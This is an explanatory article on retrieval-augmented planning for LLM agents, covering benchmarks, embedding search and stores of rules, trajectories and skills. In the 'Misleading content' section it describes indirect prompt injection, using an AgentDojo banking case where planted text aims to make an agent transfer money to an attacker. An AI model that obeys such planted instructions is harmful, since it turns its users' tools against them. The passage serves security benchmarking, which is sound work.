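# Retrieval-augmented planning for LLM agents and misleading retrieved content

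## What a planning agent is and where retrieval enters

A planning agent is a large language model (LLM) that chooses a sequence of actions, with tools or in an environment, to reach a goal such as booking a hotel, fixing a program or putting a heated potato on a simulated kitchen counter. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with the "one-shot" chatbot, which answers and stops. An agent interprets its instructions, acts, observes the outcome and updates its memory before it acts again.

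Agents often look things up while working on a task. The facts they need may be newer than the model's training data, private to one company, or known only from the agent's own earlier attempts. A retrieval layer turns the agent's situation into a query, searches a store (the collection of documents, rules, past attempts or skills), and puts the results in the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. Lewis and colleagues introduced the basic technique, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. Planning agents use it to decide what to do.

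### The agent loop

A common form of the loop is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022). At each step the agent receives an observation, may write down a thought, and takes an action. The agent carries out the action in the environment and gets a new observation back, whereas a thought only adds text to the context. The agent can use thoughts to split the goal into parts, keep track of progress or work out where to look next. An agent with the potato task might think that potatoes are often in the fridge, go to the fridge, observe that it is closed, and open it.

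In symbols, the history at step $t$ is

$$h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $x$ is the task, each $o$ an observation and each $a$ an action, with thoughts counted among the actions. The agent draws its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in light of the history. The full record of one attempt, including how it ended, is a trajectory.

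An agent can also write the whole plan before it starts. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds that this keeps the sub-tasks close to the original goal, but that an error in one step can make the plan fail unless the system has a way to revise it. Choosing step by step lets the agent adjust to what it observes, but over a very long trajectory the model may drift away from the goal. An agent that plans in advance may retrieve information once and base every step on it, while an agent that plans as it goes can retrieve again after each observation.

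### Test environments

Much of the evidence on retrieval in planning comes from a few simulated environments. One is ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text simulation of household chores with six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. It has 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in rooms that also appear in training, and 134 test tasks in rooms that do not.

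*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text world with simple simulated physics, chemistry and biology, in which an agent carries out experiments from the elementary school curriculum. It has 30 tasks in about 7,200 variations, and the agent earns partial credit for reaching subgoals.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a mock online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent searches, opens product pages and buys one item, and is scored on how well that item matches the instruction.

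*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents' security as well as their competence. It has 97 user tasks in office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, and automatic checks determine whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

None of these is new, but researchers still rely on them. For instance, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo.

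### One retrieval, step by step

In the potato task, the agent's situation $h_t$ is the instruction to put a hot potato on the countertop, plus a description of the room. A sample ALFWorld prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the agent ten commands, including "heat", "cool" and "clean", so the agent has to work out which ones this task needs and in what order.

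The retrieval layer first turns $h_t$ into a query $q_t$. The simplest method is to copy out the task description. It then scores every item in the store $M$ against the query and keeps the $k$ items with the highest scores, which is top-k retrieval. In *MemHarness* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues set $k$ to 3. The layer pastes those items into the prompt as the retrieved context $c_t$, and the model chooses its next action with both the history and the retrieved text in front of it:

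$$q_t = f(h_t), \qquad c_t = \text{top-}k(q_t, M), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, c_t).$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, likewise separates the whole store from the part the agent retrieves at a given moment. The distinction matters because a harmful item in $M$ can change an action only once it reaches $c_t$, which may be months after it was stored.

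The retrieved context can also be empty. The agent in MemHarness decides at each step whether to search. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), the model drafts an action first, and a separate selector either keeps the draft or gives the model one stored record and has it revise the draft.

A dispute over ReAct suggests that the text in an agent's context strongly affects its actions. The original prompts contained two worked examples of the same type of task the agent had to do. On ALFWorld, the best such prompt succeeded on 71% of tasks, against 45% for the best prompt with the thoughts removed, and Yao and colleagues credited the reasoning. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested variations of these prompts in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. When they moved all the thoughts in the examples to the beginning, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to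 43.3%, though Claude Opus's fell from 56.6% to 50%. Performance plummeted when they replaced the examples with ones from a different type of household task. These models are old, and newer ones may depend less on their examples. Still, a retrieval layer automates this choice of examples, with no human prompt writer to notice a poor match.

### Embeddings and keyword search

The search needs a way to score items. According to *MemRL* (2026), earlier agents usually used a fixed measure such as the cosine similarity of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The embeddings in COUNTERMEM have 512 numbers each. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists, or vectors, agree in direction:

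$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Three numbers per text are enough to see how it works. The values below are invented for the purpose.

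| Text | Vector | Length | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "put a hot potato on the countertop" | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | – |
| Item A: "warm an apple in the microwave, then leave it on the table" | (8, 6, 0) | 10 | 48 / 50 = 0.96 |
| Item B: "put a clean pan on the countertop" | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 12 / 25 = 0.48 |

For item A, the numerator is 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 0 × 0 = 48 and the denominator is 5 × 10 = 50. With $k = 1$, the search returns item A. A's vector is twice as long as the query's, but this doesn't affect the score because dividing by the lengths cancels it out.

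Keyword search would rank the two items in the opposite order. It scores an item by the words it shares with the query, and item B shares "put", "on the" and "countertop", while A shares little more than "on the". Item B would then lead the agent to the sink when it needs the microwave. Keyword search is more useful when the query contains a part number or an error code, which an embedding may confuse with similar ones. WebShop's search engine matches keywords using BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare words.

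Neither score measures whether a procedure will work. Item A is useless in a kitchen without a microwave, but its score is still 0.96. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), another survey, likewise calls for retrieval to recover usable evidence, not just records with similar wording.

### Why a wrong passage does more damage in a plan

A chatbot that relies on a wrong passage gives one wrong answer, but when a planning agent does so, the wrong action and its consequences become part of $h_{t+1}$, which the next query, retrieval and action all depend on. Yao and colleagues found a related problem when they labelled ReAct's failures by hand on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia lookups. In 23% of the failures, a search had returned nothing or nothing useful, and the model then struggled to get its reasoning back on track. A wrong but plausible passage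 gives the model less reason to search again than an unhelpful result does.

Small losses in accuracy compound over a plan. Suppose a bad passage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%. For a single answer, that is a drop of four percentage points. For a plan of 20 steps that must all succeed, the chance of success drops from $0.99^{20}$, about 82%, to $0.95^{20}$, about 36%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, so it overstates the damage for an agent that notices its mistakes. But mistakes can be hard to notice. After a failed command, ALFWorld returns only "Nothing happens", which doesn't explain the failure, and Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent without any randomness tends to repeat the same failed command.

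Some actions also cannot be undone. In WebShop, the "Buy" button ends the episode, whatever is in the basket. In ScienceWorld, an object that gets too hot catches fire and turns to ash unless the agent puts the fire out. AgentDojo's tools include bank transfers and outgoing email, which are hard to reverse in the real world. An agent that discovers on step nine that the instructions it followed on step four were wrong may be too late to correct the mistake.

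### Misleading content

Misleading content is retrieved material that makes the plan worse than it would have been without it, whatever the cause. This includes an accurate manual for the wrong version of a tool, but not a false sentence that the model ignores. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cautions that a record's presence in the context does not establish that the agent used it.

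A retrieval layer can help on average and still deliver misleading items. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, split an agent's behaviour into two parts, the probability $\mu$ that the search picks a given item $c$ and the probability $p$ that the model takes an action once it has read that item. In the notation used above,

$$\pi(a \mid h_t, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid h_t, M)\, p(a \mid h_t, c).$$

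A model might choose the right action 70% of the time without retrieval, 90% of the time with a fitting record, and 30% of the time with an ill-fitting one. If the search finds a fitting record in four cases out of five and an ill-fitting one in the fifth, the model is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. Retrieval therefore improves accuracy overall, but the ill-fitting record is still misleading because it lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points when it is retrieved.

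Detecting such a record requires comparing runs with and without it, which ordinary logs may not allow. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) argues that observations of a running system identify a memory's effect only where the retriever provides support for that memory, and that training the whole system on its results cannot by itself supply the missing comparison.

In MemHarness, Wu and colleagues trained one model and tested it on ALFWorld with and without retrieval. It succeeded on 83.0% of tasks without stored experience, 79.6% with the retrieved records pasted in unchanged, and 85.2% when it first rewrote the records to suit the current situation. The unchanged records helped with heating and cooling tasks but hurt on simple pick-and-place, cleaning and examining tasks. I would not rely on the exact figures. On test sets of ALFWorld's size, three percentage points is four or five tasks. The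 model had also trained with the rewriting step, so removing it put the model in an unfamiliar situation. On WebShop the unchanged records helped slightly, with 74.6% against 73.6% without stored experience.

Retrieved content can mislead because it does not fit the task, is out of date, or records an earlier mistake, or because someone planted it.

Planted content includes indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads as data, such as a web page or an email. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that the indirect attack is possible because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. One of the attacker's goals in the same environment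 is to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. If the attacker can get instructions to do this into text the agent reads while paying the bill, they appear in the same context as the user's request.

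## What agents store and retrieve, and how much it helps

How much retrieved text helps a planning agent depends partly on its form. A store may hold documents written for people, rules about which action can follow which, records of past attempts, advice drawn from those records, graphs that link many records, or skills, which are reusable files of instructions. Some of these supply steps that the planner must check for fit, while others require it to work out the steps itself.

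### Documents and web pages

The simplest store holds existing text, such as manuals, company policies and web pages. The retrieval layer usually splits each document into passages and saves each passage with its embedding. The planner reads the passages that score highest and works out its own actions from them.

An agent can also search a live source. *KnowAgent* (Zhu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives its agent three search actions for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups. One fetches the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article, another runs a Bing search, and the third finds the next sentence that contains a keyword. The agent is then retrieving from the open web, and its developer has no control over what is there.

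Documents are easy to collect, but few give the actions in the order an agent needs. For example, a microwave manual explains the power settings but leaves out the step of fetching a potato before heating it.

### Action rules

An action rule names an action and lists the actions that may follow it. Under Zhu and colleagues' rules for HotpotQA, an agent that has just run a search may search again, retrieve a Wikipedia article, look up a keyword or give its final answer. It cannot start with a lookup, because a lookup needs a page to look in. Their rules for ALFWorld require the agent to go to a container before opening it, and to open a closed container before taking anything out.

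Experts described each task to GPT-4, which drafted a list of actions and rules. The experts removed the redundant ones, and GPT-4 wrote the final set. At run time, the system puts all the rules for the current type of task into the prompt, along with definitions of the actions and some worked examples, so it needs no similarity search. The agent writes out its path so far before each new action.

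The rules helped a weak model a great deal. Before any extra training, Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023, completed 9.7% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks with ReAct (roughly 13 of 134) and 38.1% with the rules (roughly 51).

The choice of rules also mattered. Zhu and colleagues compared hand-written rules with rules from GPT-4, using fine-tuned versions of the 13b model. On ALFWorld the two sets performed almost equally, at 52.2% and 51.5%. On HotpotQA the hand-written rules had an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, of 39.3, while GPT-4's rules scored only 25.7. GPT-4's rules allowed fewer repeated actions, and harder questions need longer sequences of actions. A rule that forbids a necessary step is misleading content even if it suits most tasks.

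### Advice and state records

Rules about order don't cover where to find an object such as a potato. *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) added that kind of knowledge in two ways. In the first, a model compared an expert's trajectory with a weaker attempt at the same task and wrote advice, such as where the object is likely to be and which steps to follow. The researchers then trained another model, the world knowledge model, to write similar advice for new tasks. The agent doesn't retrieve this advice, because the world knowledge model generates it from its weights.

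The second part is a true store. Each entry holds a short description of a situation, the action just before it and the action an expert took next. During a task, the knowledge model describes the current situation, and the system finds the 3,000 most similar entries with the same previous action. It counts how often each next action occurs among them and mixes those proportions with the agent's own probabilities:

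$$\text{score}(a) = \gamma\, p_{\text{agent}}(a) + (1-\gamma)\, p_{\text{store}}(a).$$

The agent takes the action with the highest score. Suppose it is at the microwave with a cold potato, and its own model assigns a 60% probability to putting the potato down and 40% to heating it. If experts heated the object in 2,400 of the 3,000 entries and put it down in the other 600, then with $\gamma = 0.5$ heating scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and putting it down scores 0.4, so the agent heats the potato.

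In this design, the retrieved situation descriptions never enter the prompt. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the full system succeeded on 76.9% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, and on 75.4% with the advice alone. When Qiao and colleagues instead retrained the agent to read the situation descriptions in its prompt, success fell to 66.7%. The descriptions came from expert trajectories during training, so the drop suggests that even sound text can hurt a small model's performance.

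The store also helped less in unfamiliar rooms. Adding it to a plain trained agent raised success from 63.6% to 67.9% in rooms that appeared in training, but only from 69.4% to 70.7% in new ones. The advice added about six points in both kinds of room. Advice from the Mistral-based knowledge model even raised the success rate of GPT-4, a much stronger model, from 38.1% to 47.0% on the unseen tasks, presumably because GPT-4 lacked experience of this environment.

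### Past trajectories

An agent that stores its trajectories can use them as worked examples. An early system, *JARVIS-1* (2023), indexed each plan by both the task and what the agent saw at the time, so a search could match the situation as well as the goal. *RAP* (2024), short for retrieval-augmented planning, likewise stored past situations with their actions and observations and retrieved those most similar to the current one. It outperformed ReAct by 33.6% on ALFWorld and 13.0% on WebShop.

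Successful trajectories helped an agent in ALFWorld mostly because they came from similar tasks, and less because they showed the correct format for commands. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing them. ReAct with its fixed examples succeeded on 40% of tasks. The full ExpeL agent reached 42.5% with randomly chosen trajectories and 59% with trajectories from similar tasks. Choosing by similarity to the agent's latest thought gave 48.5%, perhaps because the examples then kept changing in the middle of a task.

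Trajectories are long, and much of their content is incidental. According to *HiPlan* (2025), retrieving whole examples can introduce noise and limit flexibility. HiPlan instead retrieves guidance at two levels, for the whole task and for the current milestone, or intermediate goal. For example, an agent that has to heat a potato and has already found one can look for help with heating without rereading an earlier search of a kitchen.

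### Abstractions drawn from trajectories

Abstractions record the general lesson of a trajectory without its details. Zhao and colleagues had their agent attempt each training task several times, with a written reflection after each failure. A model then read pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task, and groups of successes from different tasks, to maintain a numbered list of insights. One insight was to consider an object's typical use when searching for it, and the agent then looked for a pan on the stove burners.

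The model can add an insight, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new insight starts with a count of two. Edits and upvotes raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the system deletes any insight whose count reaches zero. The model votes based on its own opinion of an insight, so a plausible but wrong one can survive. At test time, the agent receives the whole list and the most similar successful trajectories.

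Insights helped more on HotpotQA, and retrieved trajectories helped more on ALFWorld. On HotpotQA, the agent answered 36% of questions correctly with insights alone, 31% with trajectories alone, and 39% with both. On ALFWorld, it completed 50% of tasks with insights alone, 55% with trajectories alone, and 59% with both. General advice about reading search results applies to many questions, whereas household tasks depend on exact commands, which a trajectory shows.

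Agent KB (Tang et al., 2025) extends the idea to a store shared by agents built on different software frameworks. An agent can then learn from a task that a different system solved, but only if the lesson still applies with the agent's own tools.

### One procedure in three forms

The potato task shows what changes between forms. The examples below are invented, but follow the styles of the systems described here. As rules, the procedure might read:

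```
take(object) -> go to(microwave)
go to(microwave) -> heat(object, microwave)
heat(object, microwave) -> go to(receptacle)
go to(receptacle) -> put(object, receptacle)
```

As a trajectory, with each action on the left and its result on the right:

```
Task: put a hot potato on the countertop
go to fridge 1                      fridge 1 is closed
open fridge 1                       potato 2 and cup 1 are inside
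take potato 2 from fridge 1         done
go to microwave 1                   microwave 1 is closed
heat potato 2 with microwave 1      done
go to countertop 1                  a knife and a plate are here
put potato 2 on countertop 1        task complete
```

And as a skill:

```
name: heat-and-place
description: Use when a task asks for a hot object in a given place.

1. Find the object. For food, try the fridge, then the countertops.
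2. Carry it to the microwave and heat it.
3. Take it to the place named in the task and put it down.
If there is no microwave, stop and report this.
```

The rules are short and apply to any object, but they leave out where to look and what to do when a step fails. They also permit sequences of actions that achieve nothing, such as heating a potato and putting it back in the fridge.

The trajectory records the exact commands and shows that they worked once, but it doesn't explain which details matter. A planner could conclude that potatoes are always in fridges, or look for "potato 2" in a kitchen that has only potato 1. The trajectory also doesn't show what to do in a kitchen without a microwave, because that never came up.

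The skill gives a purpose, an order for the steps and a fallback, but it loses the evidence behind them. The file doesn't record which kitchens its author had in mind or whether anyone followed the steps successfully. The line about a missing microwave is there only because the author thought of it.

### A graph of instructions

An agent that stores trajectories separately cannot retrieve a route that no single attempt took. Wang, Teo and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *InstructRAG* by joining successful trajectories into a graph. They call each action an instruction and a sequence of instructions a path. (An unrelated question-answering method is also called InstructRAG.)

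Each node of the graph holds a set of similar instructions. Each edge links two nodes that follow one another in some path, and records which tasks and questions used that link. To add an instruction, the system finds the most similar one already in the graph, excluding the node it has just come from. If their similarity is at least 0.4, the new instruction joins that node. Otherwise it gets a node of its own.

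For example, one stored path might compare the nationalities of the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood. It searches for Derrickson, looks up "nationality", and does the same for Wood. Another path searches for Christopher Nolan and looks up "birthplace". The two lookups are similar enough to share a node, which becomes a junction between the paths. The system can then assemble a new path that searches for Derrickson, looks up "birthplace", and does the same for Nolan. This path answers a question about where Derrickson and Nolan were born.

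To retrieve a path, the system starts at the instructions most similar to the new question and follows the edges. At each node, a small neural network receives three scores measuring the question's similarity to the closest instruction in the node, the closest task on the incoming edge, and the closest past question within that task. If the network includes the node, the system adds the node's best-matching instruction to the path. If the network rejects the node, the path ends and the search goes back to another branch. The search stops when it has three candidate paths.

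A second model compares the question with each candidate path and picks one. The planner receives that path as a suggested sequence of actions, along with definitions, worked examples and an instruction to depart from the sequence if new information requires it. The planner then follows the usual loop of thoughts, actions and observations. The quality of its final answer is the reward used to train the network that chose the nodes.

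Wang and colleagues compared this graph with earlier methods on ALFWorld's unseen tasks, using three models from 2024.

| Method | What the planner draws on | GLM-4 | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Fixed examples | 47.0% | 42.5% | 52.2% |
| World Knowledge Model | Learned advice and state records | 64.2% | 55.2% | 72.4% |
| RAP | Similar past trajectories | 64.2% | 56.7% | 72.4% |
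| InstructRAG | Paths assembled from a graph | 72.4% | 58.2% | 81.3% |

Retrieving similar trajectories worked as well here as training a separate knowledge model, and took far less work. With two of the models, InstructRAG's graph solved 11 or 12 more of the 134 tasks than RAP did, but with GPT-4o mini it solved only two more. The test tasks are described as "unseen", but the researchers added some solved examples of them to the stores of both RAP and InstructRAG.

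It is less clear how much of the gain comes from recombining paths. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V2, the full system had an F1 score of 37.2, compared with 32.9 when it retrieved whole stored paths without a graph. But it still scored 35.9 when the researchers raised the similarity threshold to 1.0, which allows only identical instructions to share a node. Merging instructions that were similar but not identical therefore added only 1.3 points.

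The graph made InstructRAG more tolerant of bad records. When failed paths made up half the store, RAP's score fell from 29.8 to 21.7, while InstructRAG's fell from 37.2 to 33.0. InstructRAG takes about 24 hours to train, plus 27 minutes to adapt to each new type of task.

### Skills

A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) describes a precursor. Its household robot stored spoken requests, each paired with a short program that carried it out. When given a new request, the system retrieved the pairs closest to it and used them as examples for writing a new program.

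Modern skills follow a common format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025. The main file begins with a name and a one-line description, which the agent uses to decide whether to open the rest. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and over two million in a later snapshot. Most are a single file, and the instructions are typically about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read) long.

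Li and colleagues also measured whether skills help. The latest version of their benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Most would take a human specialist between one and four hours. An agent attempts each task with and without a folder of expert-written skills, under otherwise identical conditions. Automatic tests then determine whether it passed.

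The researchers ran every task three times in each condition with each of 18 configurations, for 9,396 attempts in total. A configuration is a model together with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and files and runs its commands. Skill authors could explain how to handle a class of problems but not include the answer to a particular task.

Skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (16.0% to 20.1%) to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1 (32.7% to 58.4%). With 261 attempts per condition, the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Gains also varied with the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative.

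The biggest improvements came where agents lacked a specialist's method. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river-flow records. Without skills, they tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the functions to compute it, they passed 68.5% of the time. By field, the gains were 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics.

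Concise skills went with larger gains than exhaustive ones:

| Length of instructions | Gain (points) | Pass rate with skills | Pass rate without | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | 56.6% | 37.6% | 22 |
| Standard | 21.5 | 41.2% | 19.8% | 22 |
| Detailed | 14.5 | 53.8% | 39.3% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | 40.0% | 39.3% | 5 |

The pattern was similar for the number of skills. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. These comparisons are between different tasks, so they do not prove that shortening a skill would improve it. Only five tasks had comprehensive instructions. The agents also had a context limit of 8,000 tokens and lost the oldest material when they exceeded it, which would particularly disadvantage long instructions.

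The average gain probably overstates what a typical user would see. Reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark over-represents tasks where they help. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, against 6.2 for skills in general. Each task came with its own relevant skills, whereas an agent searching a large collection may pick the wrong one. The experiment also had no condition with irrelevant text of the same length, so it does not show how much of the gain depends on the skills' content.

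Agents did not benefit from skills they wrote themselves. In three configurations, an agent first wrote skills for a task, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task with them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills, while expert-written skills raised pass rates in the same configurations by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some self-written skills contained confident errors, but bad advice does not fully explain the drop. In the Codex and Gemini CLI runs, the agent never opened the skills in 10 of the 12 attempts that Li and colleagues examined.

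Even with expert-written skills, average pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Each task average comes from 54 attempts per condition, so the largest drop is only four passes, which could easily be chance. Results on an earlier version of the benchmark were more concerning, with pass rates falling on 16 of 84 tasks, including one by 39.3 points.

Li and colleagues compared individual attempts on the tasks where performance declined and found plausible causes. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, or replaced an approach the model already handled well. Others sent the agent to a tool it could not debug. The instructions were often correct in principle but lacked guidance on when to use them. The researchers propose that every skill include its expected cost, the limits of its use, and a simpler fallback.

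## How the query is formed and when the agent retrieves

A stored procedure is useful only if the search finds it. Before the planner reads anything, the retrieval layer must determine what text to use as the query, what to compare it with, how many items to return, and whether to search again later in the task.

### What each query finds

A query copied from the task description stays the same throughout the task. A retrieval layer can also build queries from the current observation, the current subgoal, a draft plan or the last error.

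Suppose an agent has to put a hot potato on the countertop. It takes a potato from the fridge, tries to heat it without walking over to the microwave, and gets the reply "Nothing happens". Here is what three queries might find in an invented store:

| Query | Closest item in the store | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Task description: "put a hot potato on the countertop" | A full attempt at "put a hot apple on the table" | Shows the whole route, but the agent must work out that it is already halfway along |
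| Current observation: "at fridge 1, which is open, holding potato 2" | An attempt at "put a chilled potato on the table" | Suggests cooling the potato |
| Last error: "heat potato 2 with microwave 1: nothing happens" | A note that heating works only when the agent is at the microwave | Fixes the failed step, but leaves out where the potato goes next |

The observation query fails because it omits the goal. An agent holding a potato at an open fridge gets the same observation whether it has to heat the potato or cool it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends that retrieval account for the current subgoal, the evidence the agent already has, and the uncertainty blocking its next decision. Here the agent knows where the potato is and wants to heat it, but doesn't know why the command failed. A query that included all this would probably find the note.

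The agent may not know in advance which details of a past episode will matter, so *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) separates searching from reading. The agent first searches an index of short descriptions, each with a summary of what the agent did and what happened. It then opens the episodes it wants and inspects the stored images, so it can ask about details that the index left out.

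### One question for the web and for memory

*Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. The agent reads the user's request and the first screen, then writes a query in the form "How to do X". A request to delete an address from the email program Thunderbird might become "How to remove an account in Thunderbird". The screen helps because users often don't name the program they are using.

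The agent sends this query to a web search engine and to a store of summaries of its own past tasks. The summaries cover successes and failures but leave out the individual clicks. A language model merges both sets of results into one guideline, which the planner uses to divide the task into subtasks. Merging them may make it harder for the planner to tell whether a piece of advice came from a website or from the agent's own experience.

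For each subtask, the agent searches again with a longer query combining the task, the subtask and some notes from the planner. This search covers a separate store of detailed action sequences from subtasks that the agent judged successful. The agent thus gets general advice while planning and exact steps when it carries out each subtask.

Agashe and colleagues removed one source at a time on 65 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop work. The full system succeeded on 26.2% of them. Success fell to 16.8% without the web, 18.5% without the subtask records, 21.4% without the task summaries and 13.8% without all three. Removing the web made the largest single difference, but that was only about six tasks. The experiment used GPT-4o, and newer models may have already learned in training much of what it had to look up.

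### Adding a draft plan

A plan can supply search terms that the request lacks. *Principles That Guide, Actions That Inform* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGA, a system for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld that first asks the model for a one-sentence plan and a confidence score. SAGA then joins the plan to the task description to form the query.

SAGA's store has three searchable levels, and the system compares the query with different fields at each. It matches summaries of single attempts by their goal, and procedures by their problem type and strategy. The top level consists of principles, which are general rules inferred from several procedures, and the system matches these by scope, condition, effect and mechanism. The search returns the top three items from each level.

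The planner then receives no principles if the confidence score is at least 0.8, at most one if it is from 0.5 up to 0.8, and up to three if it is below 0.5 or the system cannot read it. A model also rewrites each principle as one concrete instruction for the current task, or marks it "NOT APPLICABLE", in which case it is not passed to the planner.

The principles helped only when they were rewritten. On 175 ScienceWorld tasks, Qwen3.8-Max averaged 64.5 out of 100 with summaries and procedures alone, 63.9 with the principles added as written, and 66.2 with rewritten principles added instead. DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 55.0, 54.5 and 55.8 under the same three conditions. These differences are small, but in a separate comparison over 738 attempts by a smaller model, unmodified principles also hurt and rewritten ones helped.

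It is less clear whether the plan improves the search. Ye and colleagues' main ablation added components one at a time, but none of its six configurations removed the plan from the query or changed the confidence thresholds.

### Searching by error

An agent that has already attempted a task can search for help with what went wrong. *Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses one search for planning and another for correction. The planning search looks for past problems of the same type with the same goal. After the agent's first attempt, a second model summarises what the agent did, identifies likely errors and their causes, and searches for stored steps that deal with them. The agent then tries again with this advice.

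In one example, an agent had to measure the distance between the first two atoms in a protein structure file. It read the wrong lines and reported 0.961 ångströms, the length of a bond in a solvent molecule. It found the correct distance, 1.456 ångströms, when given retrieved advice to keep only genuine atom entries and check the result against known bond lengths.

Tang and colleagues tested Agent KB on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. GPT-4.1 answered 55.2% of the 165 questions correctly without Agent KB and 61.2% with it. Part of this gain may come from a second attempt, which the baseline did not get. Removing retrieval lowered accuracy to 57.6%, so the stored experience accounts for roughly six of the ten extra correct answers. Removing the model that searches based on errors reduced the number of correct answers by three.

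The system corrected 25 of GPT-4.1's wrong answers but gave wrong answers to 15 questions that GPT-4.1 had got right. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the model's output varies from run to run. But the correcting model also looks for errors without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded, so it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Searching once or at every step

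*XferAgent* (2026) uses static retrieval, searching once at the start of each ALFWorld task and adding at most ten stored entries to the prompt. In dynamic retrieval, the system searches again during the task and replaces the earlier results.

*SLEA-RL* (2026) makes a theoretical case for dynamic retrieval. It measures the value $V$ of the retrieved text $c_t$ by how much it reduces uncertainty about the best next action $a^*$, given the current observation $o_t$:

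$$V(c_t) = H(a^* \mid o_t) - H(a^* \mid c_t, o_t).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero when one action is certain to be best and highest when all actions are equally likely to be best. The paper predicts that text retrieved with the current observation will reduce entropy at least as much as text retrieved with the original task description. It argues that by step 20 of a household task, the agent's surroundings have little to do with the wording of the goal.

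This is plausible but not guaranteed. In the potato example, the observation query found less useful text than the task description did. Also, the formula measures what an ideal reader could learn from the text, but a real model may misunderstand it.

*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) directly compares static and dynamic retrieval using a system called ExpRAG, which stores full trajectories from a scripted expert. In static mode, ExpRAG compares the new task description with the stored ones. At every step in dynamic mode, it compares the attempt so far with whole stored trajectories.

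The researchers divided ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks into two groups. The 73 "easy" tasks involve placing an object, sometimes after cleaning it, or examining one under a lamp. The 61 "hard" tasks involve heating an object, cooling one, or moving two. The full store had 1,748 trajectories for easy tasks and 1,805 for hard tasks. The expert had failed in 682 of the hard-task trajectories, and the prompt labelled failed trajectories as unsuccessful.

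Without retrieval, Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, completed 4.48% of the 134 tasks. Static retrieval from the full store raised this to 39.30% with one trajectory, 50.99% with two and 64.18% with four. Some of this improvement came from learning how to use the environment, since even a store with only hard tasks raised success on easy tasks from 8.2% to 40.2%. Stronger models have much less to gain here. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Max completed 96.3% of the same tasks without memory and 99.3% with SAGA.

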